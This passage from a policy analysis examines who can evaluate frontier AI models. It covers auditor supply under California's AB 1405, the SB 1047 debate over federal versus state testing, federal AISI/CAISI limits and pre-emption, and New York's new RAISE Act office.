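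The supply of evaluators has grown. By November 2026, leading developers trusted at least five organizations to evaluate them, including the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen. But each organization covers only part of the work, and some are new to examining a developer from the inside.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, with six people working for four months on one question, amounts to two person-years of work. If five developers each needed four investigations of that size a year, evaluators would need 40 full-time specialists, more than CAISI's entire estimated staff.

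Conflict-of-interest rules could further shrink the supply of auditors. If OpenAI relied on Apollo's findings to show that it had followed its own safety framework, AB 1405 would probably bar Apollo from auditing that part of the framework, because Apollo would be judging its own work. A state with only five or six qualified evaluators might have to choose between an experienced auditor with a conflict and a less skilled one without.

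### Recognizing a poor audit

The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that independent auditors were crucial partly because the state had limited resources and expertise to carry out audits. That is a good reason to hire auditors, but the same limits also make it harder for the state to supervise them.

To supervise auditors, an agency needs to see their reports. AB 1405 requires auditors to send the report to the company they audited but does not require anyone to send GovOps a copy. The agency can investigate and obtain information after someone reports misconduct. A company that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, so GovOps would depend on reports from rival auditors, outsiders or the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

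The most useful part of an audit report for GovOps might be the list of limitations. AB 1405 requires auditors to state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. If an auditor reviewing a cybersecurity test had seen only summaries of the model's attempts, an experienced reader would ask for the full records. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for ten years, so those documents should still exist.

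In a 2024 report quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended that auditors "show their work" where no agreed standards exist. It also suggested that the government might certify auditors. A detailed account of an auditor's method would help only reviewers who were able to judge it.

Licensed accountants are regulated partly under a separate system. They can meet AB 1405's reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards. If GovOps finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. In 2025 the board warned that the bill could lead to inconsistent audits and overlapping regulation. The board can judge an accountant's independence, but it would need outside help to judge a test for dangerous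 capabilities.

Supervising auditors would also be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that GovOps expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which is between half and all of CAISI's annual appropriation. The estimate covered building and maintaining the website, managing data, running the program and handling complaints, but did not mention anyone who could evaluate a model.

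If GovOps also hired three people who had tested models elsewhere, and there were five frontier developers to audit each year, each audit could have more than seven months of one specialist's time, enough to read the report closely, question the auditor and go through many of the test records. But AB 1405 covers audits of any AI system for which state law sets requirements, including hiring software and chatbots for children, so GovOps would have to reserve those specialists for frontier models.

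## Dividing the work between state and federal government

A state without its own testers can require private audits or rely on another government's testers. The dispute over SB 1047 in 2024 produced three ways to divide the work. Federal agencies could do all the evaluation, California could build its own evaluator, or the federal institute could run the tests while the state enforced the rules. The choice depends on which body has the expertise and whether it will still have the same job a few years later.

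### Leaving evaluation to federal agencies

OpenAI made the fullest argument for federal control on grounds of technical capacity. In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI (2024) wrote that federal agencies, including the AISI, already had the expertise to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It argued that if states competed with them for "scarce talent and resources", the few available experts would be divided among more agencies. OpenAI would have left states to handle issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

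The point about weapons is hard to answer, because a state cannot clear its own staff to see nuclear secrets. The strength of the point about talent depends on how many people the state wants to hire. The AISI had about a dozen employees at the time, so a California team of 30 would have been a serious rival for staff, while a team of five, enough to review developers' documents, would not have been. Both governments were already losing the competition for talent to AI companies, including OpenAI.

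Two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, made a related argument when they asked Newsom for a veto. SIIA and CTA (2024) wrote that leading companies were already working with the AISI, and that this was a sensible way to proceed while the science of measuring AI was so young. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, had warned in April that the Frontier Model Division would develop new tests and benchmarks that might conflict with federal rules. By July the Division had no duty to develop tests, though it could still have told developers in its guidance which ones to use. In August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) again called for a national approach.

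Some California Democrats in Congress agreed with the companies. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had often defended the state's laws, including its privacy and clean air rules, from being pre-empted (overridden) by federal law. But Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly Speaker that the state should defer to Congress on this subject.

Their technical argument applies equally to federal evaluators. In an earlier letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI safety were significantly underdeveloped, and that no standardized test could yet confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm. If that was right, moving the work to Washington would not produce a reliable test either. The argument supports waiting or paying for better science, which the AISI had at least been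 given the job of improving.

Wiener replied that Congress would not act. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he also agreed with OpenAI that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said it had not done so.

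That reply is strong on regulation but weaker on evaluation. The AISI did not need a new law to test models, and within months it had tested two before their release. But it had no power to insist on access or to act on what it found. Wiener was referring to this lack of power when he complained after the veto that voluntary commitments are not enforceable.

### An evaluator in California

In these 2024 letters, no one asked for a California laboratory that could test frontier models. The bill's supporters mostly stressed how little the state would do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says the bill created no state licensing system and its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines.

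The case for a state evaluator therefore has to be pieced together, and much of it comes from Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence and science. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, also thought California was "a natural place for that to start", referring to legislation, in remarks included in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

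Newsom also noted that state agencies were already analyzing how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure, under an order he issued in September 2023. A state might well know more than a federal institute about the weak points of its own water and power systems. But such an analysis identifies what an attacker could damage, and someone would still have to test a model to find out whether it would help the attacker.

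Anthropic raised the most direct objection to California's capacity. On 23 July 2024, while the Division was still in the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the state agencies setting the standards would "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models". It argued that the agencies would have a broad but vague mandate in a field without established best practices, and might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

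Anthropic cited its own difficulties as evidence that a new state office was unlikely to write clear rules for testing models. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months writing its policy for managing dangerous models, but the company found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product launch. The state office would know less than Anthropic did, because it would not have built the model and would only read about the tests.

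Still, developing a model and testing one are different skills. The AISI did not develop frontier models either, and it made up for this partly by hiring Paul Christiano from outside government. California could have tried similar hiring on a smaller scale. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the Division would have reviewed its work.

The company asked legislators to eliminate the Division and let GovOps adjust the computing threshold, but only upward. A regulator that can only raise the threshold needs much less expertise because its mistakes can't bring new companies under the rules, though they might exempt a dangerous model.

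Anthropic also noticed that part of the July text could be read as preventing anyone but the developer from testing a model until it had been tested, which could have kept outside evaluators away altogether. The final bill reduced this risk by exempting uses exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation" from the duties a developer had to meet before using its model.

Legislators accepted the main request and removed the Division, but this did not give the state more expertise. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that some of the Division's powers had moved to GovOps, which could set binding requirements for auditors. If the state handled this badly, the audits might miss the central safety questions. The company had objected that the Division, a specialist office, lacked enough experience, but GovOps was a general agency with even less. Anthropic still thought the amended bill's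 benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Its recommendations included using third parties to assess developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). California easily found outside experts to help design a policy temporarily, but testing each new model would have required long-term staff.

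### Federal testing and state enforcement

The third arrangement would give each government the work it is better equipped to do. The AISI had testers and, in practice, access to models, while California's Attorney General could have gone to court. Anthropic came closest to proposing this arrangement. In its August letter, it said the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but it doubted Congress would act in time. The AISI would probably write non-binding guidance based on its work with AI companies, and California could use that guidance in its own regulations.

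Even the bill's opponents were willing to consider something similar. In September 2024, a business coalition asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to text published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024). In the same text, the coalition said it would support a California order or bill the following year, "perhaps building on the safety standards" the AISI had just released. CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) repeated the offer almost word for word.

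Lofgren objected that the guidance SB 1047 relied on "does not yet exist". Wiener replied that NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the risk of misuse, and that leading developers had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul that May. He thought the rules could improve with the science if the law referred to guidance instead of copying it. Both were partly right. The draft existed, but it covered how developers should manage risk and did not include the standardized test that Lofgren worried was missing.

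Getting the AISI's test results would have been harder for California than using its guidance. If the AISI had found before a release that a model could help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, nothing in SB 1047 or in the published description of the institute's agreements would have required it to tell California. Federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Under a 1951 Supreme Court decision, *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen*, an agency can also stop its employees from producing records in court without permission. California's Attorney General would therefore have needed the cooperation of the Commerce Department, which might have opposed the state's lawsuit.

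The Attorney General might have got the federal test results from the company instead of the AISI. The AISI gave developers its findings, and California law lets the Attorney General demand records in an investigation before he sues. He might have learned of a federal test from the company's statement of compliance, but a company would have had little reason to mention a test with unfavorable results.

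This arrangement could work if the two governments agreed in advance to share test results, with rules to protect trade secrets and classified information. The 2024 proposals would have given California's enforcers only federal guidance on how to test models, not the findings from any particular model.

### What the guidance clause would have been worth

SB 1047 relied on federal expertise from early on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes a spring 2024 draft that used the term "covered guidance" for material from NIST and the Division, industry best practices, and the standards of other organizations. The final bill required developers to consider guidance from the AISI, NIST, GovOps and other reputable standard-setting bodies, and it placed a similar duty on companies that ran large computing clusters.

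The bill required developers to consider federal guidance, not to follow it, so Lofgren overstated the duty when she wrote in her letter that companies had to "adhere" to voluntary guidance. A developer that read the guidance, recorded its reasons for disagreeing and did something else would have met this duty, though it would still have had to show reasonable care.

A stronger clause required GovOps's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the AISI and NIST. Suppose federal guidance had recommended ten attempts at each hacking task, and GovOps wanted 59, to detect an ability that shows up in only 5% of attempts. A developer could have satisfied both by making 59, so the state's advice would probably have counted as consistent. But the developer could have argued that it acted reasonably by following the federal advice, and GovOps would have needed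 someone able to explain why ten was too few.

The institute's renaming as CAISI would probably have mattered little, since a court would likely have treated it as the same body. The bill also named NIST, the institute's parent agency, separately, so NIST's guidance would have counted whatever happened to the institute.

The supply of guidance mattered more than the institute's name. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the AISI published a second draft of its guidance on misuse. After that, its best-known publications were evaluations of Chinese models, which are of limited use to an auditor checking an American developer. NIST continued to issue guidance, however. In October 2026, it and two other agencies issued practices for AI incidents, which developers would have had to consider if SB 1047 had been in force.

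The bill would have required GovOps to consider similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations when it updated the definition of a covered model. The most obvious was the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked. GovOps would therefore have had one less source to rely on for its 2027 deadline, and it would have had no testers of its own.

So the clause would have kept some value, but it would have been least useful if the federal government stopped studying a risk. California would then have most needed help, with no federal guidance to be consistent with and nobody else to do that research. SB 53 handles this more carefully. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's only if it is at least as strict, and must withdraw that recognition if the standard no longer qualifies.

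### An institute without its own statute

Congress had given NIST some responsibility for AI well before the AISI existed. Lofgren and Eshoo helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. The executive branch created the AISI, so lawmakers could question its plans but had not written its duties. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, reports that leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST in December 2023, urging diligence in how the AISI funded safety research.

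In its letter, OpenAI said it supported the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would have given the AISI the congressional backing it lacked. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

The revocation ended the tasks the order had set and removed the basis for a mandatory reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed but never finalized. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. The institute kept its access to models because that access came from agreements with the companies, which could continue without the order.

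After its mission changed in June 2025, the institute focused more on foreign models but kept testing American ones. The restriction on publishing a year later was a greater risk to a state that depended on federal expertise, because it could have hidden the results even while testing continued.

On the day of the veto, Lofgren said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Two years later, Congress had funded CAISI every year but had not passed a law establishing it. The bill that has come closest is H.R. 9363, which Lofgren's committee advanced in June 2026. Its author, Jay Obernolte, signed the December 2023 letter.

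A statute would prevent a president from abolishing the center by executive order and could give it lasting duties. It would not, by itself, stop an administration from removing a director after four days or moving senior staff to the White House. To prevent this, Congress would have to include specific protections, such as a fixed term for the director or a deadline for publishing results.

### Vetoes, deficits and pre-emption

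The AISI was easy to create and change because the federal executive branch could do both alone. A California office set up by law would have been harder to abolish, since a new governor could not have repealed the statute by order. But creating it required legislation, and the governor vetoed SB 1047 after it had passed both houses.

It would also have needed money every year. California must pass a balanced budget, and in June 2024, days before the July text of SB 1047, legislators closed a gap of roughly $47 billion. Fees would have given the Division some protection in a bad budget year. Without them, GovOps and the Board would have competed with schools and health care for general tax revenue, and CalCompute's long wait for funding suggests that they could have faced delays too.

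Federal law could have pre-empted the duties that SB 1047 placed on developers, auditors and computing companies. The bill addressed this in one sentence, which provided that the chapter containing those duties did not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empted it. The Board of Frontier Models and GovOps's new powers were in a different code, so if Congress had overridden the chapter, California could have been left with a nine-member board and almost nothing for it to supervise.

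In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. States with such laws also risked losing some federal broadband money.

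Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The executive order could not do it alone, so it mainly added legal and financial pressure. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, and legislators in California and Illinois passed their audit bills in 2026.

Pre-emption is also a greater threat to state enforcement than to state testing, because it removes a state's power to impose duties on companies. A state team that bought access to a public model and ran hacking tests on it would be acting as a customer, and Trump's order told officials drafting a federal law not to pre-empt states' own purchase and use of AI. California could lose the right to demand a developer's safety plan and still keep staff who could tell whether a released model was dangerous. Under the third arrangement, where the state only enforces, pre-emption would leave it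 with no role.

In September 2025, Anthropic still thought frontier safety was best handled federally, but it endorsed SB 53 because AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

### New York's office

New York has gone further than California in setting up a state body. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. The version legislators passed in June did not create a new office. Hochul and the legislators later agreed to add one inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

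The office resembles the Frontier Model Division in several ways.

| | Frontier Model Division, July 2024 text | New York's office |
|---|---|---|
| Parent agency | GovOps | Department of Financial Services |
| Source of money | Fees on developers, once appropriated | Fees on developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Power to write regulations | Mainly the computing thresholds | Yes, to carry out the act |
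| Regular publication | Summaries of certifications and incidents | A yearly report on AI safety |
| Stated duty to run models | None | None |
| Status | Never opened | The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's choice of its financial regulator was better than California's first choice, the Department of Technology. The regulator already charges companies for the cost of supervising them, and it has enforced cybersecurity rules since 2017. After it began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, it also built a specialist unit of about 60 people, twice CAISI's estimated staff. But cryptocurrency examiners mostly review records and controls, and the regulator could recruit them from banks, law firms and other regulators. People who can test frontier models are much scarcer, and fewer of them live in New York than around San Francisco.

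The office will have had about a year between the signing and the act's start date, roughly the time the AISI took to hire its first dozen people. That should be enough to find a few specialists who can read a developer's safety framework critically. It is too early to know whether New York has found them, and the office's first annual report will be better evidence than the law's text. If the office only counts incidents, that would suggest it is doing administrative work, while explaining why a developer's tests were too weak would show that someone there knows how to run them.

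Even a well-staffed office would have no general right under the act to test an unreleased model. In 2026 Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the act, joined Senator Scott Wiener and an Illinois legislator in urging AI companies to agree on limits to their pace of development and have third parties check compliance, according to Wiener's office. The legislators said the agreement would not replace state or federal action, but they did not propose that New York's new office or any other state body do the checking.
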